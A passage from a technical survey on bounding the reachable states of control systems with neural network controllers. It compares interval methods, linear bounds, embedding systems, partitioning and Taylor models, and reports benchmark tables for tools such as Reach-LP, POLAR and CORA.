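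With the controller u = −0.4x1 − x2, the closed loop is x(t+1) = Mx, where M has rows (0.8, 0.5) and (−0.4, 0). Its spectral radius ρ(M) is 0.45, but ρ(|M|) is 1. If both starting radii are 1, the position has these radii:

| Steps | Optimal box | Loop bounded as one map | Separate intervals for x and u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.24 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 1.25 | 104 |
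| 10 | 0.0015 | 1.25 | 9,600 |

Bounding the loop as one map stops the interval bounds from growing explosively. But the box then stays the same size, while the true set of states eventually shrinks by more than half per step.

### Inserting linear bounds on the network

A controller network has no short formula to substitute, but CROWN can enclose its output between two linear functions of the state. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use these functions for linear plants. To find an upper bound on one coordinate of the next state, their method works as follows:

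1. Compute the two linear bounds for each control input, valid on the current set of states.
2. Use the upper bound for inputs that raise the coordinate and the lower bound for inputs that reduce it.
3. Insert the chosen bounds into the plant's equation and add up the coefficients of each state variable.
4. Maximize the resulting linear expression over the current set.

Terms can cancel in step 3, before the method replaces any variable with an interval. If the controller is linear, the method gives the values in the "one map" column of the table above.

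Unstable ReLUs complicate this, and the tightest interval for u may not give the tightest next state. A network can compute u = −0.5x as −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x). For x in [−1, 1], both neurons are unstable, and CROWN can use either 0 or the neuron's input z as the lower line for each. The results for the plant x + u are:

| Bounds on the network | Interval for u | Interval for the next state |
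|---|---|---|
| IBP | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1.5, 1.5] |
| Lower line 0 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1, 1] |
| Lower line z | [−1, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| True range | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] |

With z as the lower line, the upper bound on u is 0.25 − 0.75x. This bound is loose for u alone, but adding x gives an upper bound on the next state of 0.25 + 0.25x, which is at most 0.5. A verifier that optimizes the slopes should therefore optimize them for the next state rather than the control input.

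Everett and colleagues tested their method, Reach-LP, on the double integrator. Their controller was a network with two hidden layers of five neurons, trained to imitate a controller that plans ten steps ahead. The comparison method, Reach-SDP, uses semidefinite programming, a slower kind of optimization. The excess area is the area of the computed set divided by that of the smallest box around sampled states, minus 1:

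| Method | Run time | Excess area |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-LP | 0.63 s | 848 |
| Reach-LP, starting set split into 16 | 9.87 s | 19.9 |
| Reach-SDP | 20.3 s | 206 |
| Reach-SDP, starting set split into 16 | 347 s | 19.4 |

An excess area of 848 means the sides of the box are about 29 times too long on average. Splitting reduces this to a factor of about 4.6. The sampled states may miss parts of the true set, so these factors could overstate the excess. In a five-step test, every method in the table except Reach-LP without splitting proved that the object avoids one region and ends in another.

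The method also handles noise in the plant and the sensors by adding the worst case at each step. Everett and colleagues applied it to a quadrotor with six state variables, three for position and three for velocity, controlled by a network with two layers of 32 neurons. Computing the reachable sets for 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight, took 4.89 seconds. They describe the bounds as meaningful over these 12 steps but do not measure how much they overestimate the true reachable sets. They also list the build-up of approximation error over many steps as an open question.

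### Letting the endpoints evolve as one system

Many plants follow nonlinear equations in continuous time. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, bound the states of such plants with an embedding system. If the plant has n state variables, the embedding system has 2n, a lower and an upper endpoint for each of the plant's variables. Simulating the embedding system once gives a box around the plant's reachable set at every moment.

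A trajectory can cross the upper face of the box in coordinate i only where x_i equals its upper endpoint. That endpoint therefore needs to move only as fast as the largest rate of change of x_i on that face, where x_i has a single known value. Jafarpour's earlier work with Davydov on equilibrium networks used the same idea by combining each neuron's weight on itself with the same bound.

Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan compare three ways to include the controller:

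- The naive method bounds u over the whole box and treats it as an outside disturbance.
- The interconnection-based method bounds u separately on each face, then combines the intervals for x and u.
- The interaction-based method inserts linear bounds on the network into the plant's equations first, and only then takes intervals.

They illustrate the difference with a linear plant,

x1' = −2x1 + x2 and x2' = x1 − 2x2 + u,

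and the controller u = −3x1 − 3x2. For a box centred at zero with radii r1 and r2, all three methods give r1 the rate −2r1 + r2. They differ in the rate for r2, and the eigenvalues of the resulting equations determine the long-run behaviour:

| Method | Rate of change of r2 | Long-run size of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 4r1 + r2 | grows like e^(2t) |
| Interconnection-based | 4r1 − 5r2 | shrinks like e^(−t) |
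| Interaction-based | 2r1 − 5r2 | shrinks like e^(−1.44t) |
| True set | – | shrinks like e^(−3t) |

The plant is stable without control, and the controller makes it more stable, yet the naive box grows. Using the faces of the box fixes the sign of x2, so its full coefficient of −5 applies. The variable x1 affects x2 directly with coefficient 1 and through the controller with coefficient −3. The interaction-based method also adds these coefficients with their signs, which gives a sum of size 2, whereas the interconnection-based method adds their sizes and gets 4.

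Wrapping causes the remaining gap between 1.44 and 3. For Moore's rotating square, an embedding system's box grows about 535-fold per revolution, and Moore's solver approaches this same limit as its steps get very short. Jafarpour and colleagues warn that even exact bounds on the rates of change can leave an excess proportional to the width of the starting set.

For a nonlinear plant, the interaction-based method uses a variant of the mean value form that expands the equations around a corner of the box instead of its centre. Every point in the box differs from the lower corner by a nonnegative amount in each coordinate, and knowing these signs makes it easy to insert the network's linear bounds. Intersecting the bounds from several corners can also tighten them. For example, the derivative of x³ on [−1, 1] lies in [0, 3]. Expanding around the lower corner gives [−1, 5] and expanding around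 the upper corner gives [−5, 1]. Their intersection is the exact range, [−1, 1], while the centred form gives [−3, 3].

### Results for vehicles

The main nonlinear test is a vehicle whose four state variables are its two position coordinates, heading and speed. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons steers it around a circular obstacle. The naive method was the fastest but gave loose bounds, and the interconnection-based method tightened them with little extra time. The interaction-based method was slower and gave tighter bounds at first, but it lost this advantage over longer horizons because it needs bounds on the derivatives of the plant's equations, which loosen as the box grows. Varying the state variables one at a time when bounding the derivatives made this method much more accurate. Intersecting the interconnection-based and interaction-based bounds on the rates of change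 was never worse than using either alone.

In an earlier paper, *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, the same group (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) also tested whether it helps to run CROWN again on every face. On the vehicle, this took much longer than running CROWN once on the whole box and evaluating its lines on each face, and it gave boxes of about the same size.

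The same paper shows that, for a linear plant, simulating the embedding system in short steps with Euler's method gives exactly the same boxes as Everett's method. Euler's method follows the current rate of change in a straight line during each step. The steps need to be short so that the plant adds only a small change to each coordinate, which keeps each coordinate's weight on itself from being negative.

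To test larger systems, Jafarpour and colleagues used a line of vehicles with four state variables each. A network controls the leader, and the others follow with a simple tracking rule. The run times for 1.5 seconds of driving are:

| Vehicles | State variables | Interconnection-based | Interaction-based | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.30 s | 0.64 s | 9.4 s |
| 9 | 36 | 0.57 s | 3.1 s | 43 s |
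| 20 | 80 | 1.0 s | 9.7 s | 316 s |
| 50 | 200 | 2.4 s | 46 s | 4,256 s |

POLAR, which uses Taylor models, was run on an easier version of the problem, without the disturbances or the limit on acceleration. The table does not compare the widths of the bounds, though, and Taylor models are usually chosen for precision. The starting set was also small, with a range of 0.05 for each position and exactly known velocities.

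Wrapping again limits the method on longer tasks. Jafarpour and colleagues verified three problems from a tool competition, including five seconds of adaptive cruise control, which took 0.4 seconds to compute. They could not verify the others because the overestimation built up over the long time horizons.

Their guarantee also assumes an exact solution of the embedding system, but the experiments use Euler's method without bounding its error. Moore's solver includes an error bound in every step. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) describes the group's interval software, which did not then account for floating-point errors either.

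### Bounding several steps at once

All of these methods draw a new box at every step. For a linear loop, a verifier could instead multiply k copies of M together and draw one box per k steps, so that |M^k| replaces |M|^k. In the double integrator example, this changes the long-run size of the box considerably:

| Steps between boxes | Long-run factor per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.84 |
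| 3 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.57 |
| No intermediate boxes | 0.45 |

Merging only two steps is enough to make the box shrink.

When a feedback loop contains a network, the verifier has to unroll the loop, as it would a recurrent network. Each step then resembles a block with a skip connection: the plant carries the old state forward and the controller adds a correction. A method such as CROWN can trace a later state back through both branches to the starting set, so coefficients can cancel across steps as well as within them.

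Bounding several steps together takes more computation than bounding them separately. If the controller has three affine layers and the verifier traces every layer's bounds back to the start, ten separate steps need 10 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 60 layer steps, while ten steps together need 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465. Disturbances add another set of variables for each step. Bounding more steps together removes the wrapping between them but not the error from the activation functions, because the network's linear bounds are still approximate wherever a ReLU is unstable. A verifier can therefore trace back a few steps at a time and enclose the states in a box between groups.

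### Splitting the set as time passes

A verifier can also split the starting set into boxes and follow each one separately. In the double integrator example, the computed radius of the position after five steps falls from 1.25 with one box to 0.65 with four and 0.12 with 256. The true radius is 0.047.

This works only if the parts stay separate. The algorithm in Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan's earlier paper draws one box around all the parts at each step and then splits that box again. This tightens the bounds on the network and on the plant's nonlinear terms but cannot remove wrapping. Even with infinitely many parts, the new outer box has radius |M|r, so the position's radius in the example would stay at 1.25.

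Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, keep the parts separate and decide during the computation where and when to split. Between two updates of the control input, their algorithm treats each part as follows:

1. Simulate the part's embedding system for a fraction of the interval, such as a tenth.
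2. Divide the new width by the old one to estimate how fast the box is growing.
3. Extrapolate the width to the end of the interval.
4. If the result exceeds a chosen limit, go back and cut the part in half along every coordinate. Otherwise, complete the interval.

The algorithm can stop refining the network's bounds before it stops splitting, so that many small parts share one run of CROWN. Running CROWN usually takes most of the computing time.

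A theorem in the paper explains why this helps. The distance between the box's endpoints and any true trajectory is at most

e^(ct)·d + ℓ·(e^(ct) − 1)/c·δ,

plus a similar term for disturbances. Here d is the initial distance, δ is the largest error in the network's bounds, and ℓ limits how strongly the control input affects the plant. The growth rate c is the largest value of μ∞ for the embedding system's derivative matrix, the same measure that determined whether a damped box converges for an equilibrium network. Splitting a part reduces d, running CROWN on smaller parts reduces δ, and choosing the parts that grow fastest targets the places where c is largest. If c is negative, the effect of the initial uncertainty fades.

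For the four-variable vehicle over 1.25 seconds, Harapanahalli and colleagues compared their algorithm with splitting everything at the start. Two rounds of splitting produce up to 256 parts, and CROWN runs on up to 16 or up to 256 boxes:

| Splitting | Boxes for CROWN | Run time | Final volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 16 | 1.85 s | 1.99 |
| Guided, width limit 0.2 | up to 16 | 1.58 s | 1.69 |
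| Guided, width limit 0.25 | up to 16 | 1.24 s | 1.85 |
| At the start | 256 | 4.27 s | 0.80 |
| Guided, width limit 0.2 | up to 256 | 3.33 s | 0.79 |
| Guided, width limit 0.25 | up to 256 | 2.64 s | 0.99 |

The guidance reduces the time by 14% to 38% and has a mixed effect on the volume. Running CROWN on more boxes matters far more for precision. Even the smallest final volume is about 50,000 times that of the starting box, which is equivalent to making the sides about 15 times as long. Some of this growth may be real, since the controller can steer different starting points onto different paths.

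On the double integrator, the tightest result of each method after five steps was:

| Method | Run time | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Guided splitting | 0.83 s | 0.0075 |
| Same bounds, split at the start | 1.47 s | 0.0090 |
| Reach-LP, split into 16 | 3.15 s | 0.010 |
| ReachLipBnB, which splits using a Lipschitz constant | 3.68 s | 0.012 |

Guided splitting took about a quarter of Reach-LP's time and gave a smaller area. The second row suggests that much of the time saved comes from the group's other choices, such as sharing CROWN's results among parts, rather than from the guidance.

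Splitting can only postpone exponential growth. If a box doubles in width at every step, cutting all its sides in half delays the growth by one step. For the vehicle, each such cut multiplies the number of parts by 16.

### Changing coordinates

The parallelepiped method avoided repeated wrapping by letting the axes move with the set. A simpler version for a feedback loop chooses new axes once and keeps them. For the double integrator, suitable coordinates are

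y1 = x1 and y2 = 2x1 + 2.5x2.

In these coordinates the closed loop has rows (0.4, 0.2) and (−0.2, 0.4), so each step rotates and shrinks the state. The matrix of absolute values has a spectral radius of 0.6, compared with 1 in the original coordinates. The starting box has radii 1 and 4.5 in the new coordinates, which is an overestimate because its sides do not line up with the new axes. This overestimation occurs only once, and the box then shrinks by about 40% per step. After ten steps, the position's radius is 0.017, compared with 1.25 in the original coordinates and a true value of 0.0015.

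Activation functions prevent this change of coordinates in a recurrent network but not here, because a controller only reads the state. If x = Py, the controller's first layer computes WPy + b, so the verifier can replace W with WP without adding any excess.

P is hard to choose. Axes that suit the loop near its target may fit badly elsewhere, because the plant's equations and the active ReLUs change with the state. Updating the axes at every step would account for these changes, but the axes could become ill-conditioned, as in the parallelepiped method. *Improving the fidelity of mixed-monotone reachable set approximations via state transformations* (Abate and Coogan, 2021) proposed state transformations for embedding systems.

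Another option is to keep the original coordinates and add new ones. Everett and colleagues can bound the state in any chosen set of directions, which gives a polygon, or a polytope in higher dimensions, instead of a box. For the double integrator, the sets became tighter as the number of sides increased from 4 to 8 and then 35, but the run time grew in proportion to the number of sides. For a mechanical oscillator, Jafarpour and colleagues added x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 as extra state variables and used their bounds to narrow the intervals for x1 and x2. This helped them prove that the oscillator reaches its target region, but the proof took 5.6 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for POLAR.

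Two approaches from 2026 avoid passing a box from step to step. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* propagates hybrid zonotopes instead. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, whose factored formula appeared in the first section, train a controller so that interval arithmetic can prove that the closed loop is contracting. If the contraction rate is c in a suitable norm, the reachable set stays inside a ball around one simulated trajectory, and the ball's radius shrinks in proportion to e^(−ct). They use interval arithmetic only to check the contraction condition over a region of states, so its overestimation cannot accumulate over time.

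## Controllers with smooth activations: Taylor models

When a linear bound is used for a smooth activation function such as tanh or the sigmoid, the function's curvature becomes part of the error. Every neuron whose input varies adds to this error, and in a feedback loop the error carries into the next step along with the state. A Taylor model reduces the error by approximating the activation function with a polynomial.

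A Taylor model consists of a polynomial p, an interval I called the remainder, and a box D called the domain. It encloses a function f if f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in D. Neumaier traces the idea to the mathematical physicist Oscar Lanford, around 1980. Berz and Makino, who also proposed the blunting method, popularised Taylor models from 1996 and used them to compute guaranteed bounds on an asteroid's orbit.

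### Adding, multiplying and composing Taylor models

Neher and colleagues explain the arithmetic with two second-order models, both on the domain [−ln 2, ln 2], or about [−0.69, 0.69]:

- e^x: 1 + x + x²/2 + [−0.112, 0.112]
- cos x: 1 − x²/2 + [0, 0.010]

To add them, a program adds the polynomials and adds the remainders. The x² terms cancel, leaving 2 + x + [−0.112, 0.122]. Multiplication takes three steps:

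1. Multiply the polynomials, which gives 1 + x − x³/2 − x⁴/4.
2. Keep the terms up to degree 2 and move the ranges of the others into the remainder.
3. Multiply each remainder by the range of the other polynomial, multiply the two remainders together, and add all of these to the new remainder.

The result is 1 + x + [−0.34, 0.30]. Neher and colleagues print the remainder as [−0.295, 0.485] because of two misplaced decimal points, but their interval still happens to enclose the function.

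Composition inserts one model into the polynomial of another, and the domain of the outer model must contain every value the inner model can produce. The remainder of the exponential model holds only for inputs up to 0.69, while the cosine takes values from 0.77 to 1. Inserting the cosine model into the exponential one therefore gives an invalid enclosure of e^(cos x), 5/2 − x² + [−0.161, 0.162]. At x = 0 its upper bound is 2.662, but the true value is e, or about 2.718. Recalculating the exponential's remainder on [−1, 1] gives a valid enclosure, 5/2 − x² + [−0.503, 0.504].

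In a neural network, the inner model describes a neuron's input and the outer one describes its activation function. The program has to bound the neuron's input before it can choose a polynomial for the activation. Errors can then compound, because a wide remainder widens the domain the polynomial has to cover, the polynomial fits worse on that domain, and the next remainder is wider still.

### One tanh unit

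Suppose that a plant adds its control input to its state and that the controller is a single neuron, u = −tanh(x). The next state is then x − tanh(x), in which most of the dependence on x cancels. Let x = 0.5 + s, with s between −0.1 and 0.1. The first- and second-order models of the next state are:

- first order: 0.0379 + 0.2136s + [0, 0.0039]
- second order: 0.0379 + 0.2136s + 0.3634s² + [−0.00017, 0.00017]

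The coefficient 0.2136 is what remains after subtracting the slope of tanh, 0.7864, from 1. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Next state | Excess width |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | [−0.137, 0.220] | 0.31 |
| First order | [0.0165, 0.0631] | 0.0036 |
| Second order, each term bounded separately | [0.0164, 0.0630] | 0.0038 |
| Second order, exact range of the polynomial | [0.0200, 0.0630] | 0.00013 |
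| True range | [0.0201, 0.0630] | 0 |

Most of the improvement comes from the linear term, which lets x cancel. The quadratic term shrinks the remainder by another factor of about 11, but this narrows the final interval only if the program bounds the polynomial well. Bounding 0.2136s and 0.3634s² separately ignores that both contain s, so the dependency problem returns. Here the polynomial increases over the whole domain, so evaluating it at the endpoints gives its exact range. Neumaier notes that with simple interval evaluation, a Taylor model of any degree has only approximation order 2, like a centred form. Achieving a higher order in many variables is intractable in general.

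When a Taylor model is an input to another calculation, its range does not have to be bounded yet. The s² term stays in the polynomial, where later terms can cancel it.

Higher degrees help only on narrow enough intervals. The Taylor series of tanh around 0 converges only for inputs smaller in magnitude than π/2. At x = 3, where tanh is 0.995, the third-degree polynomial equals −6 and the fifth-degree one equals 26.4. IBP bounds a single tanh exactly on any interval.

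### What polynomials do not fix

Neumaier wrote *Taylor forms* in response to a debate about how much these models achieve, including a claim by Berz of a "practical elimination of the wrapping effect". The paper accepts that they are very good at cancellation. One of its examples is

1/(1 + x) + 1/(1 − x) − 2/(1 − x²),

which is zero for every x it allows. For x in [−0.1, 0.1], plain interval arithmetic returns an interval of width 0.42 and a centred form one of width 0.08. A third-degree Taylor model reduces this to 0.0004, and a fifth-degree one to 0.000004. Where little cancels, the gain over a centred form is slight. For 1/(1 − x) − 1/(2 − x), both methods give a radius of about 3r/4 on a small interval [−r, r], whatever the degree.

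Polynomials can also describe curved sets. Neher and colleagues follow the solutions of u' = v and v' = u² from a small square of starting points. After one step of 0.1, the model for v contains the term 0.1a², where a is the starting deviation in u, so the set has begun to curve. Lohner's solver AWA, which uses rotated boxes, gives bounds of similar quality at first, but its boxes start to grow rapidly near time 2.8, and it stops at 3.75. COSY INFINITY, the Taylor model software from Berz's group, continues to time 6, the end of the test.

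The remainder, however, is an ordinary box, so it is still subject to the wrapping effect. For a linear recurrence y(t+1) = Ay(t), the polynomial has degree 1 and represents the true set exactly, apart from rounding. Each step turns a remainder with radius vector e into one with radius vector at least |A|e, so the remainder grows like ρ(|A|)^t. With a rotation of 45 degrees per step, a rounding error of 10^(−16) reaches 1 after about 107 steps. With Neumaier's example matrix, which has ρ(A) = 2 and ρ(|A|) = 10, it takes only 16. Raising the polynomial's degree does not slow this growth, because a linear system has no higher-order terms to capture.

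### Shrink wrapping and preconditioning

Berz and Makino answered the problem with two techniques. Shrink wrapping removes the remainder by enlarging the polynomial part of the set until it covers everything that the remainder covered:

1. Set the constant terms aside and multiply by the inverse of the linear part, so that the polynomial becomes x plus small nonlinear terms.
2. From bounds on those terms, their derivatives and the remainder, calculate a factor q slightly above 1.
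3. Multiply the polynomial by q, restore the constants and delete the remainder.

Shrink wrapping can tighten later bounds even when it makes the current set larger. *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited* (Bünger, 2017) gives a simple example. Squaring the model x + [−0.1, 0.1] on [−1, 1] gives x² + [−0.21, 0.21], whose range is [−0.21, 1.21]. Shrink wrapping first replaces the model with 1.1x, which has the same range, and the square of that is 1.21x², with range [0, 1.21]. The lower bound is now 0 because the uncertainty is part of the x term, so it is squared along with x instead of being added as a separate interval.

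Bünger also found that the published theorem behind the method is false. The theorem enlarges the set by multiplying the polynomial's output by a factor q, but the enlarged set sometimes misses a thin region near a corner of the original. This can happen even when the nonlinear terms and the remainder are arbitrarily small. In one counterexample, the gap is too narrow to see in a plot of the whole set, but any gap invalidates the guarantee. Bünger corrects the theorem by stretching the domain instead, replacing q·p(x) with p(qx), and proves the inclusion with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

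On linear systems, shrink wrapping behaves like the parallelepiped method and fails for the same reason when the eigenvalues differ in magnitude. Neumaier adds that shrink wrapping discards the relation to the original starting point the first time it is used.

Preconditioning keeps that relation by writing the set as a composition of two models. The right model maps the starting variables to an intermediate box, and the left model maps that box to the current state. One step works as follows:

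1. Move only the left model forward in time.
2. Factorise its linear part as QR, as Lohner's method does.
3. Keep the constant terms and Q in the left model, and move everything else into the right model.
4. Rescale so that the range of the right model lies in the domain of the left one.

Step 4 is the composition rule again, and without it the bounds would not be valid. Because Q is orthogonal, the left model stays well-conditioned. Neher and colleagues tested the variants on three linear systems with three variables each, up to time 100:

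| System | No treatment of remainders | Shrink wrapping | QR preconditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction | ±4 × 10^22 | ±10^111 | tight |
| Rotation | ±8 × 10^36 | tight | tight |
| Both | ±9 × 10^43 | ±10^107 | tight |

Interval methods with parallelepipeds and with QR failed and succeeded on the same systems. But upright boxes did well on the contraction, and Neher and colleagues could not explain why the untreated Taylor models failed there.

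Taylor models reduce overestimation on nonlinear problems but take more computing time. For the asteroid, Neumaier reports that, with both programs carefully tuned, overestimation per revolution was about 1,000 times smaller with Taylor models, which took about 60 times as much computing time. AWA completed only about three revolutions.

### Three ways to model a controller

Taylor models already worked for differential equations, so an early verifier, Verisig, turned the network into differential equations as well. For a fixed input z, let y(t) be the sigmoid of tz. Then

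y' = z·y(1 − y), with y(0) = 1/2 and y(1) = sigmoid(z).

Solving this equation over one unit of time therefore gives the neuron's output. The whole network becomes a hybrid system, which alternates between continuous motion and sudden switches from one layer to the next. Existing tools can analyse such systems, but *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the approach does not scale beyond very small controllers.

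ReachNN fits a single polynomial to the whole controller rather than working layer by layer. It uses Bernstein polynomials, which are weighted averages of a function's values at evenly spaced points. Constructing them requires no derivatives, so the method works with any continuous activation function. To bound the error, the program compares the polynomial with the network at sample points and uses a Lipschitz constant to add a margin for the error between those points. The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 100 samples per input, two inputs need 10,000 samples and six need 10^12.

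Verisig 2.0 and POLAR instead pass Taylor models through the network one layer at a time. Each activation function has a single input, so it is easy to approximate no matter how many states the plant has. Each neuron's model remains a polynomial in the plant's starting state, so terms can cancel between the controller and the plant, and across control steps. Verisig 2.0 uses Taylor expansions and standard composition, and POLAR differs from it in two ways.

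The first change is the choice of polynomial. For every neuron, POLAR tries both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial and keeps whichever leaves the smaller remainder after composition. The comparison has to come after composition because the polynomial that fits the activation more closely can end up with the larger remainder. In a sigmoid example of this, Huang and colleagues give the remainders as about ±0.047 for the closer fit and ±0.025 for the other. The first figure seems too high, because the linear term contributes 0.025 and everything else less than 0.001, so the real difference is only about 2%.

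POLAR also keeps remainders symbolic. An ordinary Taylor model multiplies a remainder of radius r by |Q1W1| in one layer and by |Q2W2| in the next, where W holds a layer's weights and Q the linear coefficients of its activation polynomials. POLAR stores the matrix product and calculates |Q2W2Q1W1|r only at the network's output. Merging adjacent affine layers gives the same gain. In the earlier example, where two layers turn x and y into 2x and 2y, a remainder of 0.01 grows to 0.02 instead of 0.04 if the activations have slope 1. Nonlinear terms still produce ordinary remainders in each layer, and the time for the extra matrix products grows with the square of the number of layers.

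Huang and colleagues measured both changes on a quadrotor with 12 state variables over 50 control steps, using polynomials of degree 4. The table gives the final width of the remainder for the altitude:

| Starting radius | Taylor only | With symbolic remainders | With both changes | Time with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00049 | 0.000062 | 0.000062 | 270 s |
| 0.1 | 0.0016 | 0.00019 | 0.00019 | 304 s |
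| 0.2 | 0.0050 | 0.00092 | 0.00081 | 396 s |
| 0.4 | failed | failed | 0.037 | 1,271 s |

Symbolic remainders make the larger difference, a factor of about eight in the first two rows. Bernstein polynomials matter when the set is large. Even in the last row, POLAR chose them for only about 3% of the neurons, but the calculation failed without them. The last doubling of the radius made the remainder 46 times wider, which is consistent with wider remainders enlarging the domains and larger domains widening the remainders in turn.

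The same study compares POLAR with Verisig 2.0 and a later version of ReachNN that runs on a graphics processor. The times are in seconds, and a dash means that the tool does not support the problem:

| Problem | States | Hidden layers | POLAR | ReachNN | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 2, tanh | 2 | 2 × 20 | 3 | 75 | failed |
| Benchmark 5, sigmoid | 3 | 3 × 100 | 25 | 41 | 280 |
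| Benchmark 6, sigmoid | 4 | 3 × 20 | 30 | 13,350 | 121 |
| Adaptive cruise control, tanh | 6 | 3 × 20 | 312 | failed | 5,045 |
| Attitude control, sigmoid | 6 | 3 × 64 | 194 | – | failed |
| Quadrotor, sigmoid | 12 | 3 × 64 | 1,271 | – | failed |

On the quadrotor, Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours to compute three control steps, and at the fourth step its remainders for the controller's output reached 10^15. A sigmoid's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so almost all of that width came from using polynomials on domains too wide for them to approximate the sigmoid well. Intersecting each neuron's range with its IBP interval, as Rump and Kashiwagi do for affine forms, would at least have prevented such large values.

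### ReLUs and polynomial zonotopes

ReLU has no Taylor expansion at zero because its slope jumps there, so Verisig 2.0 does not support ReLU controllers. POLAR uses a Bernstein polynomial for every unstable ReLU, meaning one whose input can be either positive or negative. For a stable ReLU, it keeps the input's Taylor model if the input is never negative and replaces it with zero if the input is never positive.

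The error is easy to calculate for an unstable ReLU. A Bernstein polynomial of a convex function never falls below the function, and for this ReLU the gap is largest at zero. If the gap there is g, POLAR lowers the polynomial by g/2 and uses the remainder [−g/2, g/2]. This rule needs no samples or safety margin. In *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), an improved version of the tool with this rule finished one ReLU problem in 1.8 seconds instead of 7.1 and gave tighter sets.

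With degree 1, the polynomial is the straight line between the endpoints, and the rule is the one DeepZ uses for zonotopes. The error on [−1, 1] is 1/4. Degree 2 gives (x + 1)²/4 − 1/8, with an error of 1/8. Raising the degree further reduces the error slowly, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the degree, and at degree 16 it is still 0.049.

Polynomial zonotopes also use curved approximations. They extend ordinary zonotopes with powers and products of the noise symbols, such as ε1² and ε1ε2. For x(x − 1) on [0, 1], a polynomial zonotope can store −1/4 + ε1²/4, which has the exact range [−1/4, 0], while affine arithmetic gives [−1/2, 0].

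For an unstable ReLU on [−1, 1], the quadratic with the smallest possible error is x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16, which is off by at most 1/16. With x = ε1, the output becomes

1/16 + ε1/2 + ε1²/2 + ε2/16,

where the new symbol ε2 stands for the error. The pair of neurons that compute |x| and x shows the effect of each approximation:

| Approximation of each ReLU | Error | Bounds on \|x\| | Bounds on x |
|---|---|---|---|
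| Line (zonotope) | 1/4 | [0, 1] | [−1.5, 1.5] |
| Bernstein, degree 2 | 1/8 | [0, 1] | [−1.25, 1.25] |
| Closest quadratic | 1/16 | [0, 1.25] | [−1.125, 1.125] |
| True range | 0 | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] |

A smaller error for each neuron does not guarantee tighter bounds on every combination of neurons. For example, the closest quadratic gives the best bounds on x but the worst on |x|.

The error symbol ε2 also avoids the wrapping that Neumaier criticised. A Taylor model encloses the error in a box, and the next layer encloses it in a box again. A polynomial zonotope keeps ε2 as an additional symbol, and affine layers transform its coefficients exactly. As with ordinary zonotopes, this lasts only until the program has to reduce the number of symbols.

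### Results by type of set

The POLAR-Express study ran seven tools on the same problems. These are the times in seconds for four of the larger ones, all with tanh or sigmoid controllers:

| Tool | Sets | Cruise control | Spacecraft docking | Attitude | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | Taylor models | 2.8 | 45.5 | 8.6 | 529 |
| Verisig 2.0 | Taylor models | 1,980 | unknown | unknown | failed |
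| CORA | polynomial zonotopes | 3.7 | 33.5 | 1.9 | invalid |
| JuliaReach | zonotopes and Taylor models | unknown | 37.3 | 19.9 | unknown |
| RINO | intervals and interval Taylor series | 10.1 | crashed | 121 | crashed |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow* | intervals and Taylor models | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| NNV | star sets | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

"Unknown" means the computed set was too large to settle the question, or the tool stopped after a few steps. "Invalid" means CORA's set did not contain some simulated trajectories, so its bounds could not be correct.

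The sixth row shows that a strong network verifier is not enough. α,β-CROWN bounds the controller tightly, but in this combination it passes only an interval for the control input to Flow*, which follows the plant with Taylor models, so the relation between state and input is lost at every step. Wang and colleagues used this combination as a baseline. It verified none of their problems, although it did show that two benchmark controllers miss their targets.

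How a tool handles the remainders of its Taylor models matters as much as the polynomials. POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 both use Taylor models and compute nearly the same sets on small problems, but POLAR-Express is hundreds of times faster on cruise control and solves three problems that Verisig 2.0 cannot.

A yearly competition now tracks progress on such systems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe 12 benchmarks and four tools:

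- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes.
- CROWN-Reach inserts CROWN's linear bounds into Taylor models of the plant, which repairs the weakness of the earlier pairing, and splits the starting set.
- immrax, from the group behind the embedding systems of the last section, uses intervals and polytopes.
- JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant.

CORA settled 21 of its 23 problem instances, with 14 proofs and 7 refutations. One of the proofs, for a cart that balances a pole, covers a starting set with only 40% of the intended radius in each dimension. A selection of its results shows what makes a problem hard:

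| Problem | States | Hidden layers | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | proved | 8.0 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | proved | 5.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | proved | 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | unknown | 95 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | proved | 412 s |
| Navigation, training on sets | 4 | 2 × 64 | proved | 2.3 s |

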